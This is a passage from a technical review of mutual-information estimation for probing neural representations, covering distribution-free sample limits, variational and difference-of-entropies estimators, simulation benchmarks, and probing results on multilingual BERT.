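The argument for the best probe also fails when the question is how easy the information is to extract. The best probe might need a million examples and several hidden layers to find information that a linear probe could find in another representation with a hundred examples. For this question, a learning curve, a code length, or the best score within a restricted family of probes is more useful than the highest bound. The amount of data or the probe family should match the system the researcher has in mind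 for using the information, such as the network's next layer.

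## Theorems on why large mutual information cannot be certified from samples

A better probe raises the bound by lowering the cross-entropy, but the bound also depends on the label entropy. With 16 tags, a researcher can count the labels and estimate their entropy to within a small fraction of a bit. If each label is a whole sentence, almost every label in the sample occurs only once, and the counts don't show whether there are a billion possible sentences or far more. McAllester and Stratos prove that without prior knowledge of the distribution, no method can use N samples to certify much more than 2 ln N nats of mutual information.

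### The theorem

A distribution-free high-confidence lower bound is a number computed from samples that, whatever the true distribution, stays at or below the true value with a stated high probability. Theorem 1.1 of McAllester and Stratos limits how large such a number can be. Let B be any rule that turns N independent pairs of representation and label into a number. Suppose that for every joint distribution of R and Y, with probability at least 0.99,

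B ≤ I(Y;R)

Then for every joint distribution and every N ≥ 50, with probability at least 0.96,

B ≤ 2 ln N + 5 nats

This ceiling doesn't depend on the true mutual information. Even if a representation carries 500 bits about the label, with 1,000 samples B will be below about 27 bits at least 96 percent of the time. Doubling the sample raises the ceiling by only 2 bits, so it is 34 bits for 10,000 samples and 47 bits for a million. Certifying 100 bits would take more than 90 trillion samples.

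The theorem assumes that B is a valid lower bound for every distribution. A rule that always outputs 500 bits exceeds the ceiling, but it is invalid whenever the true mutual information is below 500 bits.

### How the proof works

Mutual information never exceeds the label entropy, so any valid lower bound on the mutual information is also a valid lower bound on the label entropy. It is therefore enough to show that samples can't certify a large entropy. (This argument is for discrete labels. The continuous case follows by dividing the space into cells.)

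Suppose we draw 1,000 samples of a label with an enormous number of possible values. We can alter the label's distribution by keeping the probabilities of the 34 million most common values and spreading the remaining probability evenly over the next 34 million, so that rarer values never occur. The altered distribution has at most 68 million values, so its entropy is at most about 26 bits, however large the original entropy was.

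A sample of 1,000 labels hardly ever shows which distribution it came from. The i-th most common value has a probability of at most 1/i, because at least i values are that common and their probabilities can't add up to more than one. So in both distributions, each value outside the 34 million most common has a probability below 1 in 34 million. The 1,000 samples form about 500,000 pairs, so the chance that any of these rare values occurs twice is at most about 1.5 percent. Without such a repeat, both distributions produce the same kind of sample, with some common values and some rare ones that occur once each.

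Since B is valid for the altered distribution, it is at most 26 bits there with probability at least 0.99. A repeat has probability at most 1.5 percent under each distribution, so B is also at most 26 bits under the original distribution with probability at least 0.96. For general N, the proof keeps the kN² most common values and uses another kN² values for the tail, which gives a ceiling of ln(2kN²) nats. With k = 34, this is 2 ln N + 4.2, slightly below the ceiling in the theorem.

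The factor of 2 comes from the number of pairs of samples, which grows as N². Repeats become likely once N² is comparable to the number of equally common values, so N samples can provide evidence that there are at least roughly N² values, but not enough to distinguish N² values from infinitely many.

### Which estimators the proof covers

The two samples in this argument contain different rare values, so they are interchangeable only for a rule that ignores what the values are. McAllester and Stratos write out the proof for rules that depend only on the sample's "type", meaning how many values occur once, how many occur twice, and so on. Theorem 1.1 also covers methods that use the values themselves, such as probes and language models, but the detailed proof does not.

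A different replacement distribution also covers rules that examine the content of the samples. This distribution picks uniformly at random from N² pairs drawn independently from the true distribution, so its mutual information is at most ln(N²), or 2 ln N nats. In N samples from it, the chance of picking the same one of the N² pairs twice is less than one half. If no pair is picked twice, the samples are exactly N independent pairs from the true distribution, so these rules can't detect the replacement.

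Suppose B exceeded 2 ln N with probability above 0.02 on the true distribution. It would then exceed 2 ln N with probability above 0.01 on the replacements, averaged over the choice of the N² pairs, so B would be invalid for at least one replacement. Therefore, any rule that is valid for every distribution stays at or below 2 ln N nats with probability at least 0.98, whether it counts labels or trains a neural network.

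### Ceilings on bounds that use a critic

Variational bounds such as Donsker–Varadhan, NWJ and InfoNCE don't need the label entropy, because they compare a critic's scores on real and shuffled pairs. But they have similar limits, which researchers first noticed in practice.

The Donsker–Varadhan bound is the average score f over real pairs minus the logarithm of the average of exp(f) over shuffled pairs. Suppose the scores range from 0 to F. The estimate is largest, at F, when all N sampled real pairs score F and all N sampled shuffled pairs score 0. But if shuffled pairs scored F with probability 1/N, a sample of N would still contain no such pair at least a quarter of the time. The true average of exp(f) would then be at least exp(F)/N, so the true bound would be at most F − (F − ln N) = ln N. A lower bound guaranteed with high confidence has to allow for this possibility, so it can't exceed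 ln N.

McAllester and Stratos extend this ceiling to every lower bound on a KL divergence D(p‖q), of which mutual information is a special case. In their Theorem 3.1, the researcher knows p completely and has N samples from q. Replacing a fraction 1/N of q with p reduces the divergence to at most ln N, and at least a quarter of the time, N samples do not reveal the replacement. A lower bound that is valid with probability 1 − δ is therefore at most ln N with probability at least 1 − 4δ.

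This contradicted a result for MINE, a method by Belghazi and colleagues that trains a neural network as the critic in the Donsker–Varadhan bound. They had claimed that the number of samples needed for an accurate estimate grows only polynomially. McAllester and Stratos traced the error to the proof's use of Hoeffding's inequality, which it applied with the range of the scores even though the bound averages their exponentials, whose range is exponentially larger.

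The InfoNCE estimate is at most log K for any sample, where K is the number of candidate labels. InfoNCE takes the logarithm of a ratio: the exponentiated score of a vector's own label divided by the average exponentiated score over all K candidates. That average includes the vector's own label, so it is at least 1/K of the numerator, and the ratio is at most K. With 128 candidates, the estimate can't exceed 7 bits, even with a perfect critic and unlimited data. An estimate of 120 bits would require at least 2¹²⁰ candidates.

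*Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation* (2025) studies InfoNCE-anchor, a modified version of InfoNCE. As the number of candidates grows, InfoNCE-anchor approaches a family of bounds that ranges from NWJ, the loosest, to Donsker–Varadhan, the tightest. Neither of these two has a ceiling like log K, but their estimates become extremely noisy when the mutual information is large.

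Song and Ermon (2019), in *Understanding the Limitations of Variational Mutual Information Estimators*, showed how noisy they are, even with the ideal critic. Let w = p(y|r)/p(y), the ratio that the ideal critic would learn. Its average over shuffled pairs is exactly 1, but both bounds have to estimate this average from n shuffled samples. The average of w² over shuffled pairs equals the average of w over real pairs, and

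E_real[w] ≥ exp(E_real[ln w]) = exp(I)

with I in nats. The variance of the estimated average is therefore at least (exp(I) − 1)/n. The NWJ estimate has at least this variance too, however many real pairs there are, and the same limit applies to Donsker–Varadhan when n is large. If the mutual information is 10 nats, a standard deviation of 0.1 nats takes at least 2.2 million shuffled pairs. At 20 nats it takes about 49 billion.

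Song and Ermon reduce the estimate's variance by clipping very large and very small ratios before averaging them. However, clipping the largest ratios can make the average too small and the estimate too high, so it is no longer guaranteed to be a lower bound.

These problems are mild for 16 tags, because exp(I) can't exceed 16, and a probe avoids them entirely because it doesn't use shuffled pairs.

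### When the limits apply to probes

To certify a cross-entropy bound, a researcher needs an upper limit on the probe's expected cross-entropy and a lower limit on the label entropy. Hoeffding's inequality easily gives the upper limit if the probe never assigns a label less than some fixed positive probability. The margin shrinks as 1/√N, even when the true cross-entropy is hundreds of bits. The same upper limit applies to H(Y|R), because H(Y|R) is at most the expected cross-entropy.

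The upper limit on entropy has to use the cross-entropy of a model that was fixed before testing. *Why Any Distribution-Free Lower-Bound Estimator for Mutual Information Can’t Beat ln N*, a blog explanation of the theorem, wrongly bases the limit on the sample's own entropy. A thousand different random 128-bit strings have a sample entropy of about 10 bits, although the true entropy is 128 bits.

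The ceiling of 2 ln N + 5 nats matters only when the label entropy exceeds it. The table gives the largest possible information for several kinds of label, and the number of samples N at which the ceiling reaches that value.

| Label | Largest possible information (bits) | Samples needed for the ceiling to reach it |
|---|---|---|
| One of 16 part-of-speech tags | 4 | below the theorem's minimum of 50 |
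| One of 50,000 vocabulary items | 15.6 | below the theorem's minimum of 50 |
| One of 8 billion people | 32.9 | about 7,300 |
| Binary parse tree of a 30-word sentence | 49.8 | about 2.6 million |
| Any 128-bit string | 128 | about 1.5 × 10¹⁸ |

With 16 tags, the mutual information is at most 4 bits, well below the theorem's ceiling of 34 bits for 10,000 samples, so the theorem has no practical effect. The same is true of most probing studies, because their labels come from short lists. *Beyond Maximum Likelihood*, a 2014 paper on entropy estimation, cites the result that estimating the entropy of a variable with k known values takes on the order of k/ln k samples, which is very few when k is 16.

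The ceiling does matter when the label is a sentence, a parse tree or a person's identity. Splitting a sentence into words doesn't avoid it. The entropy of a sentence is the sum of each word's entropy given the words before it, but after ten words or so, the same preceding words rarely recur. A language model's loss gives only an upper limit on this entropy, because another model might predict the next word better.

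An unknown entropy is still easier to bound from below than from both sides, because the plug-in estimate is biased downward and that bias can't invalidate a lower bound. A two-sided bound requires controlling the bias, which introduces a factor that grows exponentially with the number of dimensions in the setting of *From Pixels to Privacy-Sensitive Features*. But the plug-in estimate from N labels can't exceed log N, so it may be far below the true entropy when labels rarely repeat.

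A researcher can also group the labels into fewer classes, for example by training a probe to predict which of 1,000 groups a person belongs to rather than the exact person. Grouping cannot add information, so a valid lower bound for the groups is also valid for the people. This bound can be at most 10 bits of the possible 33, but that may be enough to show that the activations reveal something about identity.

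### Why a small value cannot be certified either

With 16 tags, samples can certify that a representation carries a lot of information about the tag, but not that it carries little. *On the Estimation of Information Measures of Continuous Distributions* (Pichler, Piantanida and Koliander, 2020) proves this using a single random number between 0 and 1 as the representation. The proof divides the interval into M tiny cells and gives each cell a randomly chosen tag, which stays fixed. The number determines the tag, so the mutual information is 4 bits if the 16 tags are equally likely.

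If the number of cells M is much larger than N², the N samples almost always fall in N different cells, and their tags look like independent random draws. An estimator that correctly returns almost zero for unrelated data will also return almost zero here, for at least one assignment of tags to cells. An encrypted tag in a network's activations could cause the same problem. Without assumptions about how tags relate to vectors, nobody can certify that the mutual information is much below the label entropy. Proving that one representation carries more information than another usually requires such an upper limit for the second.

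If the label is also continuous, the mutual information may have no upper limit. Pichler and colleagues construct pairs of variables that are independent except in a rare case that N samples usually miss. In that case, one variable determines the other so precisely that the mutual information can be arbitrarily large. They credit a general version of this kind of result to Donoho, who in 1988 studied properties of a density that samples can bound from only one side.

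### When the label entropy is known

The 2 ln N ceiling does not apply if the researcher knows the label entropy. Suppose a researcher puts a random 128-bit key in each prompt to test whether a network's activations retain it. Every key is equally likely, so the researcher knows the label entropy is exactly 128 bits without estimating it from samples.

Suppose the activations hold a perfect copy of the key, and the probe reads it out. To limit the loss from a possible mistake, the probe gives 99 percent of its probability to the key it reads and spreads the other 1 percent evenly over all 2¹²⁸ keys. Its loss is 0.0145 bits when it is right and at most 134.6 bits when it is wrong. It makes no mistakes on 1,000 test keys.

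With 95 percent confidence, Hoeffding's inequality adds a margin of

134.6 × √(ln 20 / 2,000) = 5.2 bits

to the average loss. The expected cross-entropy is therefore at most 5.2 bits, and the mutual information is at least 122.8 bits. At 99 percent confidence, the level in Theorem 1.1, the guaranteed value is 121.5 bits. Both are far above the 27-bit ceiling for 1,000 samples.

Hoeffding's inequality gives quite a loose bound here because the loss is almost constant. With no mistakes in 1,000 tests, an exact binomial calculation puts the error rate below 0.46 percent with 99 percent confidence. The expected cross-entropy is then at most 0.63 bits, which raises the guaranteed mutual information to 127.4 bits.

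This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the certificate is valid only if the keys are uniform. Suppose a faulty generator makes each 128-bit key from a 24-bit seed. There are only 16.8 million possible keys, so the mutual information is at most 24 bits. A sample of 1,000 keys contains no repeats 97 percent of the time, and the same calculation would still give more than 120 bits. A test on the samples alone could easily miss the fault, so the researcher has to know how the generator works.

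Other assumptions can remove the ceiling. Pichler and colleagues get valid limits for a continuous variable if its density has a known maximum steepness and the variable stays within a known range, though they point out that samples can't confirm such assumptions. Their method divides each coordinate into M intervals, and with K coordinates its error is small only if M^K is much smaller than N. For a representation with 768 coordinates, even two intervals each would be far too many.

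### Estimating both entropies with models

The difference-of-entropies estimator gives up the guarantee and can therefore report large values. It uses two models. One, m(y), predicts the label without the representation, and the other is the probe, q(y|r). The estimate is the difference between their held-out losses:

(average of −log m(y)) − (average of −log q(y|r))

Each average is easy to measure, and its expected value is an upper bound on the entropy it replaces. But the difference between two upper bounds is not a bound, in either direction, on the difference between the entropies. If the label model's cross-entropy is 30 bits above H(Y) and the probe's is 20 bits above H(Y|R), the estimate is 10 bits too high, and if the excesses are swapped, it is 10 bits too low.

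McAllester and Stratos proposed this estimator and tried it on pairs of related news articles and on English–German translations. A recurrent language model predicted one text in each pair without using the other, and a translation-style model predicted it from the other. The estimates were 120 bits for the articles and 55 bits for the translations. The article model had 68,348 training pairs, but by Theorem 1.1, a distribution-free certificate for 120 bits would need about 10¹⁷.

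The estimates are plausible because a related article makes many names and events easier to predict. They would be too high if a better language model could predict the articles much more accurately on their own, without a similar improvement in predicting them from the related article. McAllester and Stratos compare lower bounds on entropy to "proofs of the non-existence of superintelligence". Certifying that a text has at least 100 bits of entropy requires showing that no possible model could predict it with an average loss below 100 bits.

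For the faulty key generator, a label model that treats all 128-bit strings as equally likely has a cross-entropy of 128 bits, while the probe's is close to zero. The estimate is therefore nearly 128 bits, although the true mutual information is at most 24 bits.

Making the two models' mistakes more alike can reduce the error. In *A Neural Difference-of-Entropies Estimator for Mutual Information*, Ni and Lotz (2025) fit both models with a single normalizing flow, an invertible network that turns a simple distribution into a complicated one and gives its exact density. The full network predicts one variable from the other. Setting the weights that connect the two variables to zero makes it a model of the predicted variable alone. Because the two models share their other weights, some of their errors may cancel. Ni and Lotz call the estimator unbiased, but if either fit is imperfect, the expected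 error can still be positive or negative.

### Exponential sample sizes

*Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation* (Foresti, Franzese and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with an example. Let X be uniform between 0 and 1, divide the interval into n equal cells, and let Y be the number of the cell that contains X. X determines Y, so the mutual information I is ln n nats. Seeing every value of Y takes at least n = exp(I) samples, which is about 485 million at 20 nats.

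The most that an estimator without assumptions can certify is closer to 2 ln N than to the ln N they conclude, because repeated values provide evidence about the entropy long before every value has appeared. For example, if Y has a million equally likely values, 10,000 samples contain about 50 repeated pairs. The necessary sample size is therefore closer to exp(I/2), which is still exponential in I. For I = 20 nats, this reduces 485 million samples to about 22,000.

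The exponential growth can disappear if the researcher knows the form of the distribution. For two Gaussian variables with correlation ρ,

I = −½ ln(1 − ρ²) nats

When the correlation ρ is close to 1, a small error in ρ causes a large error in the estimated mutual information, but the sampling error in ρ also shrinks in proportion to 1 − ρ². The two effects nearly cancel, so 10,000 samples give the mutual information to within about 0.01 nats even when it is large. Rounding on a computer is a separate problem. Foresti and colleagues calculate that a correlation of 1 − 10⁻⁶ corresponds to only 6.56 nats. An upward rounding error of 10⁻⁶ would make that correlation 1 and the estimate infinite.

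They also analyse MINDE, which estimates mutual information with a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise from data. The model learns the score, the rate at which the log density changes from point to point, both with and without the other variable as input. If the scores are smooth enough, the number of samples needed grows in proportion to the number of coordinates, and more slowly than the mutual information I. But for two Gaussian variables, the steepness of the score grows roughly as exp(2I) until the method's minimum noise level limits it. The favourable result therefore holds when the information is spread over many coordinates, with a little in each.

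### Limits on expected log density ratios

Amalanshu, Squires and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Implicit Expected Log Density Ratios*, extend the McAllester–Stratos argument to a wider class of quantities. An expected log density ratio is the average of log[p₀(x)/p₁(x)] when x comes from a third distribution, p*. It equals

D(p*‖p₁) − D(p*‖p₀)

Mutual information is the case where p* and p₀ are both the joint distribution and p₁ is the distribution of shuffled pairs. The difference between two probes' cross-entropies is the case where p* is the true distribution and p₀ and p₁ come from the probes' predictions.

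The limits depend on which distributions the researcher can compute. Suppose the researcher has formulas for p₀ and p₁ and N samples from p*. If a confidence interval is valid for every p* with probability 1 − δ, then with probability at least 1 − 8δ its width is at least

[D(p₀‖p₁) + D(p₁‖p₀)] / N

The reason is that N samples can easily miss a fraction 1/N of p*, and this fraction might favour either p₀ or p₁.

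The limit is much more severe if the researcher knows p* but has only N samples each from p₀ and p₁. Even without samples, the answer must lie between −D(p*‖p₀) and D(p*‖p₁), so the width of this range is the sum of the two divergences. Mixing a fraction 1/N of p* into p₀ or p₁, as in the proof for KL divergences, shows that a valid interval has a width of at least

D(p*‖p₀) + D(p*‖p₁) − 2 ln N

in nats, again with probability at least 1 − 8δ. The samples can therefore shorten the range by at most 2 ln N.

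Amalanshu and colleagues state this second limit for samples from p*, with p₀ and p₁ known, but it can't hold in that setting. If p₀ and p₁ are the same, the expected log ratio is zero, so an arbitrarily narrow interval around zero is always valid, however far p* is from both.

Comparing two probes on test data is subject to the milder limit because the researcher can compute the probability each probe assigns to every label. If those probabilities have a floor, a paired comparison remains reliable at ordinary test-set sizes, even when the label entropy is too large to certify.

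## Simulations in which the true mutual information is known

The theorems limit what anyone can guarantee for every distribution, but an estimate without a guarantee may still be close to the truth. To measure how close, researchers generate data whose mutual information they can calculate, then compare an estimator's output with the true value. There are many such tests, but most use two continuous variables, X and Y, which makes them less informative about probes.

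### Building a test with a known answer

The simplest test uses Gaussian variables. Suppose X and Y have d coordinates each, and every coordinate of X has a correlation of ρ with the matching coordinate of Y and none with the others. The information from the d pairs adds up, so

I(X;Y) = −(d/2) ln(1 − ρ²) nats

With 128 coordinates and a correlation ρ of 0.5, the true mutual information is 18.41 nats. The researcher can set it to any value by choosing ρ. However, the variables depend on each other only through their correlations, which are unusually easy to estimate. A method that assumes Gaussian data may do well here and badly on other data.

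Transforming X and Y separately, for example by cubing every coordinate or winding the points into a spiral, can make the data harder without changing the true mutual information, as long as each transformation is invertible. Foresti and colleagues train neural networks to bend Gaussian data into two interleaved half-moons or an S-shaped sheet. But invertible transformations also leave the underlying dependence unchanged, so they can't turn a Gaussian into every possible joint distribution.

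The transformation also has to be invertible in practice. Abdelaleem and colleagues passed ten-dimensional Gaussian variables through fixed random networks, and every estimator they tried gave a value below the nominal one. They attribute this to the networks flattening parts of their input, which destroys some of the information. If so, the nominal value was too high. The problem disappeared with 500 output coordinates, because some coordinates preserve what others flatten.

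Real images need a different method. We can draw a digit from 0 to 9 uniformly at random and then independently pick two images of that digit. The images share no information beyond the digit, so if each one clearly shows which digit it is, their mutual information is exactly the entropy of the digit, ln 10 = 2.30 nats. Redrawing the second image's digit at random half the time would reduce this to 0.63 nats. For larger values, Foresti and colleagues scale the brightness of the two images by a pair of dependent random numbers.

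### McAllester and Stratos's experiment

In 2020, McAllester and Stratos compared their difference-of-entropies estimator with several bounds that use a critic, using the Gaussian test with 128 coordinates. The true mutual information was 4.13, 18.41 and 106.29 nats at correlations of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.9. Each estimator trained for 3,000 steps on batches of 128 new pairs. The table gives the final estimates in nats.

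| True value | InfoNCE | NWJ | Donsker–Varadhan | Difference of entropies, Gaussian | Difference of entropies, logistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.13 | 2.73 | 1.99 | 2.72 | 4.19 | 4.13 |
| 18.41 | 4.82 | 9.25 | 10.27 | 18.38 | 18.42 |
| 106.29 | 4.85 | 50.46 | 61.96 | 104.18 | 104.16 |

InfoNCE stopped at 4.85 nats, which is ln 128, the ceiling for its batch size. The difference-of-entropies estimator stayed within about 2 percent of the true value, sometimes slightly above it. Nobody could have certified its last result with a distribution-free lower bound, though, because such a bound cannot exceed about 31 nats for the 384,000 total training pairs.

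Three features of the experiment made it easy. First, McAllester and Stratos tuned the settings of every estimator, including the competing bounds, to bring its final estimate as close as possible to the known answer, which is impossible with real data. They warn that the Donsker–Varadhan and NWJ figures in the table do not show how often those estimators broke down numerically. Second, the Gaussian version of their own estimator had exactly the right form for the data. The logistic version did just as well with the wrong form, but the error was mild because a logistic distribution is also bell-shaped. Third, the estimators received new data at every step, so none could overfit. Abdelaleem and colleagues criticise this practice because real datasets are finite.

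The true mutual information is also known for the shuffled news articles and translations. It is zero, and the estimates were about −2.4 and −2.6 bits. The articles average nearly 300 words, so their error is less than 0.01 bits per word, and it is small compared with the 120 bits estimated for the unshuffled articles. But the shuffled test only checks the estimator at zero, where the second model just has to learn to ignore its input, so we can't tell from it how far off the 120-bit estimate might be.

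### The 2026 benchmark

In July 2026, Foresti and colleagues published a much broader comparison. They tested three classes of estimator:

- Nearest-neighbour methods, called KSG and WKL, infer how dense the data are around each point from the distance to its neighbours. They need no training.
- Variational methods train a critic. The benchmark includes the Donsker–Varadhan, NWJ and InfoNCE bounds.
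- Generative methods model the data themselves. The benchmark uses two versions of MINDE, the diffusion-based estimator. MINDE-C models one variable given the other, and MINDE-J models both together.

One experiment fixed the training set at 100,000 pairs and increased the number of coordinates, with 2 nats of information in each. The table shows the estimates in nats, averaged over ten runs. In the last column, each Gaussian coordinate is converted to a uniform one, which doesn't change the true value of 128 nats.

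| Method | 1 coordinate (true: 2) | 4 coordinates (true: 8) | 64 coordinates (true: 128) | 64 uniform coordinates (true: 128) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KSG | 2.00 | 7.38 | 4.95 | 4.50 |
| WKL | 2.00 | 8.23 | 60.7 | 10.1 |
| Donsker–Varadhan | 1.98 | 6.66 | 9.51 | 9.21 |
| NWJ | 1.97 | 5.71 | 5.84 | 5.87 |
| InfoNCE | 1.80 | 5.95 | 6.24 | 6.24 |
| MINDE-C | 1.97 | 7.81 | 99.6 | 50.1 |
| MINDE-J | 1.97 | 7.82 | 103.1 | 30.9 |

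When the true mutual information is 2 nats, almost any method gives an adequate estimate. At 128 nats, the variational methods all level off below 10 nats, with InfoNCE at exactly ln 512. KSG gives a lower estimate at 128 nats than at 8. Only the diffusion models come close to the true value, and their estimates fall by half or more when the coordinates are converted to uniform distributions.

Diffusion models also need the most data. With four coordinates and a true value of 8 nats, MINDE-C estimated 360 nats from 100 pairs, 29 from 1,000 and 8.1 from 10,000. InfoNCE was too low at every sample size, but never by more than about 3.2 nats, so it is much safer for small samples when the true value is unknown.

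Estimates also level off when the data have few coordinates. In tests with one to three coordinates and 10,000 pairs, Foresti and colleagues raised the true mutual information from 0 to 10 nats. For Gaussian data at 10 nats, the average errors ranged from 1.9 nats for MINDE-J to 4.6 for NWJ. At 5 nats, errors were larger on a curved, S-shaped sheet (1.5 to 3.2 nats) than on the Gaussian data (0.3 to 1.2 nats).

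The ranking of estimators depends on the test, and Foresti and colleagues conclude that there is "no universal winner". For Gaussian data with 3 nats of mutual information, the Donsker–Varadhan bound was the most accurate, with an error of 0.05 nats, and MINDE-J was the least accurate, with an error of 1.70 nats. At 10 nats, MINDE-J was the most accurate. On a heavy-tailed distribution with 10 nats, the most accurate was WKL, which takes far less computation than the other two.

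### Raw images and compressed ones

Foresti and colleagues made 50,000 pairs of raw handwritten-digit images, each with 784 pixels. When the pairs shared 2.3 nats of information about the digit, the errors were 0.40 nats for Donsker–Varadhan, 0.51 for MINDE-C and 1.36 for NWJ. The nearest-neighbour methods and InfoNCE didn't finish within the time limit. When the pairs shared 5 nats through their brightness instead, MINDE-C was off by 0.93 nats and Donsker–Varadhan by 2.30.

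Foresti and colleagues report that the variational methods failed completely on raw photographs from CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. They then used a trained image network to compress each photograph to a vector of 16 or 512 numbers, and paired the vectors by class. On these vectors, the three variational methods had errors of at most about 0.05 nats for true values up to 2.3 nats. With 16 numbers, KSG had errors of 0.01 nats or less, while MINDE-C had errors of up to 0.23 nats. With 512 numbers, MINDE-C failed numerically.

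This is encouraging for probes, because they also work on vectors that a trained network has already computed. But image networks are usually trained on class labels. If this one was, its vectors already separated the classes, which made the estimation easier. Probing for a property that the network was never trained to predict may be closer in difficulty to working from the raw photographs.

### Five hundred coordinates and 256 samples

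Abdelaleem and colleagues asked how much data an estimator needs when the variables have many coordinates but the dependence between them is simple. They started with ten pairs of correlated Gaussian numbers, with 4 bits of mutual information in total, and mapped each side to 500 coordinates with fixed random networks. Their method recovered close to 4 bits from 256 samples, about half the number of coordinates.

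It trains a critic until the score on test data peaks, then reports the score on the training data at that point. This score isn't a lower bound even on average, because overfitting can inflate it. To correct the remaining bias, it splits the data into two, three and so on up to ten equal parts, repeats the estimate on each part, and extrapolates the trend to unlimited data. If the trend isn't a straight line, it reports a failure instead of a number. The idea is the same as retraining a probe on half its data to see how much the loss rises.

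The estimates were less accurate when the true mutual information was higher. When it was 8 bits, InfoNCE gave an estimate near 7, the maximum possible with its batches of 128. SMILE, Song and Ermon's estimator with clipped ratios, gave estimates that were far too high when it had plenty of data. A version of SMILE that penalizes overly precise internal codes stayed accurate.

Spreading the same 4 bits over more underlying pairs made the estimates even worse. With ten pairs, each has a correlation of about 0.65. The correlation falls to 0.23 with 100 pairs and 0.11 with 500, and in both cases the estimates stayed well below 4 bits even with about 100,000 samples. So the number of underlying dimensions mattered much more than the 500 visible coordinates.

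A 16-way label always has few underlying dimensions in this sense. All the information a vector contains about the label is captured by the 16 label probabilities given the vector, and 15 of them are enough because they sum to one. However, a probe still has to learn to compute those numbers from the vector, which may be difficult.

On real images, the same method gave 3.13 ± 0.12 bits from 16,384 pairs of digits, one rotated and one overlaid with noise. The nominal value is 3.32 bits. The shortfall of 0.19 bits (0.13 nats) is much smaller than the errors in Foresti and colleagues' digit test, even though that test used three times as many pairs. The comparison is rough because the two tests used different images and networks, but it suggests that the training procedure matters as much as the choice of bound.

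When photographs are noisy, pairing them by class no longer gives a known mutual information. CIFAR-100 has 100 classes, so paired images would share 6.6 bits if every photograph revealed its class. With a pretrained image network, the estimate levelled off at about 4 bits. Abdelaleem and colleagues attribute this to classes that look alike. If they are right, the true value is below 6.6 bits, but nobody knows by how much, so the test can't show whether 4 bits is correct.

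### Diffusion models between 10 and 15

*MMG* (Yu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) uses diffusion models differently. The method adds noise to X and trains a network to remove it, both with and without Y as an input. Having Y reduces the error, and the mutual information is half the area between the two error curves, taken over all noise levels. The estimate is neither an upper nor a lower bound, because it subtracts one curve from the other and the denoising is imperfect in both cases.

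They first ran the 40 tasks of Czyż and colleagues' benchmark, training on 100,000 samples and testing on 10,000. By their count, the best version succeeded on 39 tasks and MINDE on 35. The true mutual information is no more than about 1.7 nats in any task, but single runs could still be far off. On a heavy-tailed task with a true value of 0.45 nats, estimates from one of the weaker versions averaged 0.77, with a standard deviation of 1.06 across runs.

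Yu and colleagues also tested true values between 10 and 15, using three-dimensional Gaussian variables and two transformed versions of them. All the methods performed poorly on the spiral version. In one case with a true value of 9.90, the better of two variants gave 8.08 and the other gave 6.93, which are 18 and 30 percent too low. The variant that did best on the 40 easy tasks was not the best here. It measures the distance between the network's outputs with and without the hint, which keeps the estimate stable. But an imperfect network's outputs are too similar in the two cases, so the estimate is too low. A researcher who doesn't know the rough size of the true value can't tell which variant to trust.

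### Tests with a classifier and a few labels

None of the experiments so far involves a probe. With 16 tags, the mutual information can't exceed 2.77 nats, so the failures at 10 or 128 nats are irrelevant. The estimator most similar to a probe is McAllester and Stratos's, which becomes the cross-entropy bound when the label entropy is known. But except for the shuffled texts, their tests with known mutual information used continuous variables.

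Foresti and colleagues do include some discrete labels. In one test, X is a Gaussian number and Y is the number of the interval that contains it. With 10,000 samples and a true mutual information of 2 nats, the three variational methods had errors of 0.03 to 0.07 nats. At 10 nats, which requires more than 22,000 labels, they were off by about 4 nats or more. WKL returned zero whatever the true value was. The benchmark doesn't include a classifier trained with cross-entropy, although adding one would be simple.

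Qin and colleagues ran the test most similar to a probe. They drew 12,000 points from each of five overlapping Gaussian clusters, centred at 0, ±2 and ±4 in every coordinate, and trained a four-layer softmax classifier to name the cluster. The mutual information has no closed formula, but the densities are known, so averaging the exact log ratio over many samples gives the true value almost exactly. The five labels are equally common, so the label entropy is 1.61 nats. The best possible accuracy in the table follows from the distances between the centres.

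| Coordinates | True value (nats) | Classifier's estimate (nats) | Best possible accuracy | Classifier's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.03 | 0.99 | 75% | 74% |
| 2 | 1.30 | 1.28 | 87% | 85% |
| 5 | 1.54 | 1.48 | 98% | 94% |
| 10 | 1.60 | 1.54 | 99.9% | 98% |

Every estimate is below the true mutual information, as the bound requires, by at most 0.06 nats. This gap is at most 4 percent of the mutual information, but it can be much larger relative to the remaining uncertainty. With ten coordinates, the true conditional entropy is about 0.01 nats, and the classifier's cross-entropy is about 0.07.

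The estimates for clusters of unequal size were less accurate in higher dimensions. If the ordinary softmax estimates again include 0.12 nats too much label entropy, the corrected estimates are 1.29 nats with five coordinates and 1.24 with ten. The true values are 1.44 and 1.48, so the corrected estimates would be too low by 0.15 and 0.24 nats, even though the clusters had 90,000 points in total.

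Five round clusters in ten dimensions differ greatly from a language model's activations, which have hundreds or thousands of coordinates and no known density. For a closer test, a researcher could take real activations, choose a fixed function that turns each vector into 16 tag probabilities, and draw the labels from those probabilities. The researcher would then know the true p(y|r) for every vector, could average its entropy to get the conditional entropy, and could measure any probe's gap directly. The results would depend heavily on the function chosen, because a linear one would make linear probes look perfect.

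## Measurements on trained language and speech models

The true mutual information between a label and the activations of a network trained on real text or speech is unknown, so researchers can't check an estimate against it. They can still check whether several estimates are consistent with each other. By the data-processing inequality, if a second representation is a function of a first, the second can't carry more information about the label. Published estimates are sometimes higher for the second, in which case the cross-entropy bound for the first is below the true value by at least the difference between the two estimates.

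### Multilingual BERT in eleven languages

In the 2020 paper in which they argued for strong probes, Pimentel and colleagues also measured multilingual BERT, a version of BERT trained on text in many languages. They used corpora in Basque, Czech, English, Finnish, Indonesian, Korean, Marathi, Tamil, Telugu, Turkish and Urdu, annotated with parts of speech and dependency labels. A dependency label names the relation between a word and the word it depends on. In "greed can blind love", for example, *love* is the direct object of *blind*. To predict a dependency label, the probe received the vectors of both words.

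Each of their probes was the best of 50 on validation data, and each hidden layer was half as wide as the one before it. Their label entropy was a plug-in estimate from counts on the same corpora.

For comparison, they used control functions. Each control function, c, identifies the word from its BERT vector and replaces that vector with a fixed one for the word. This is possible in principle if BERT never gives two different words the same vector. In terms of mutual information, the gain is

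gain = I(Y;R) − I(Y;c(R)) = H(Y|c(R)) − H(Y|R)

The gain measures how much the context adds to the information the word alone gives about the label. The true gain is never negative, by the data-processing inequality. The estimate replaces both conditional entropies with the probes' cross-entropies.

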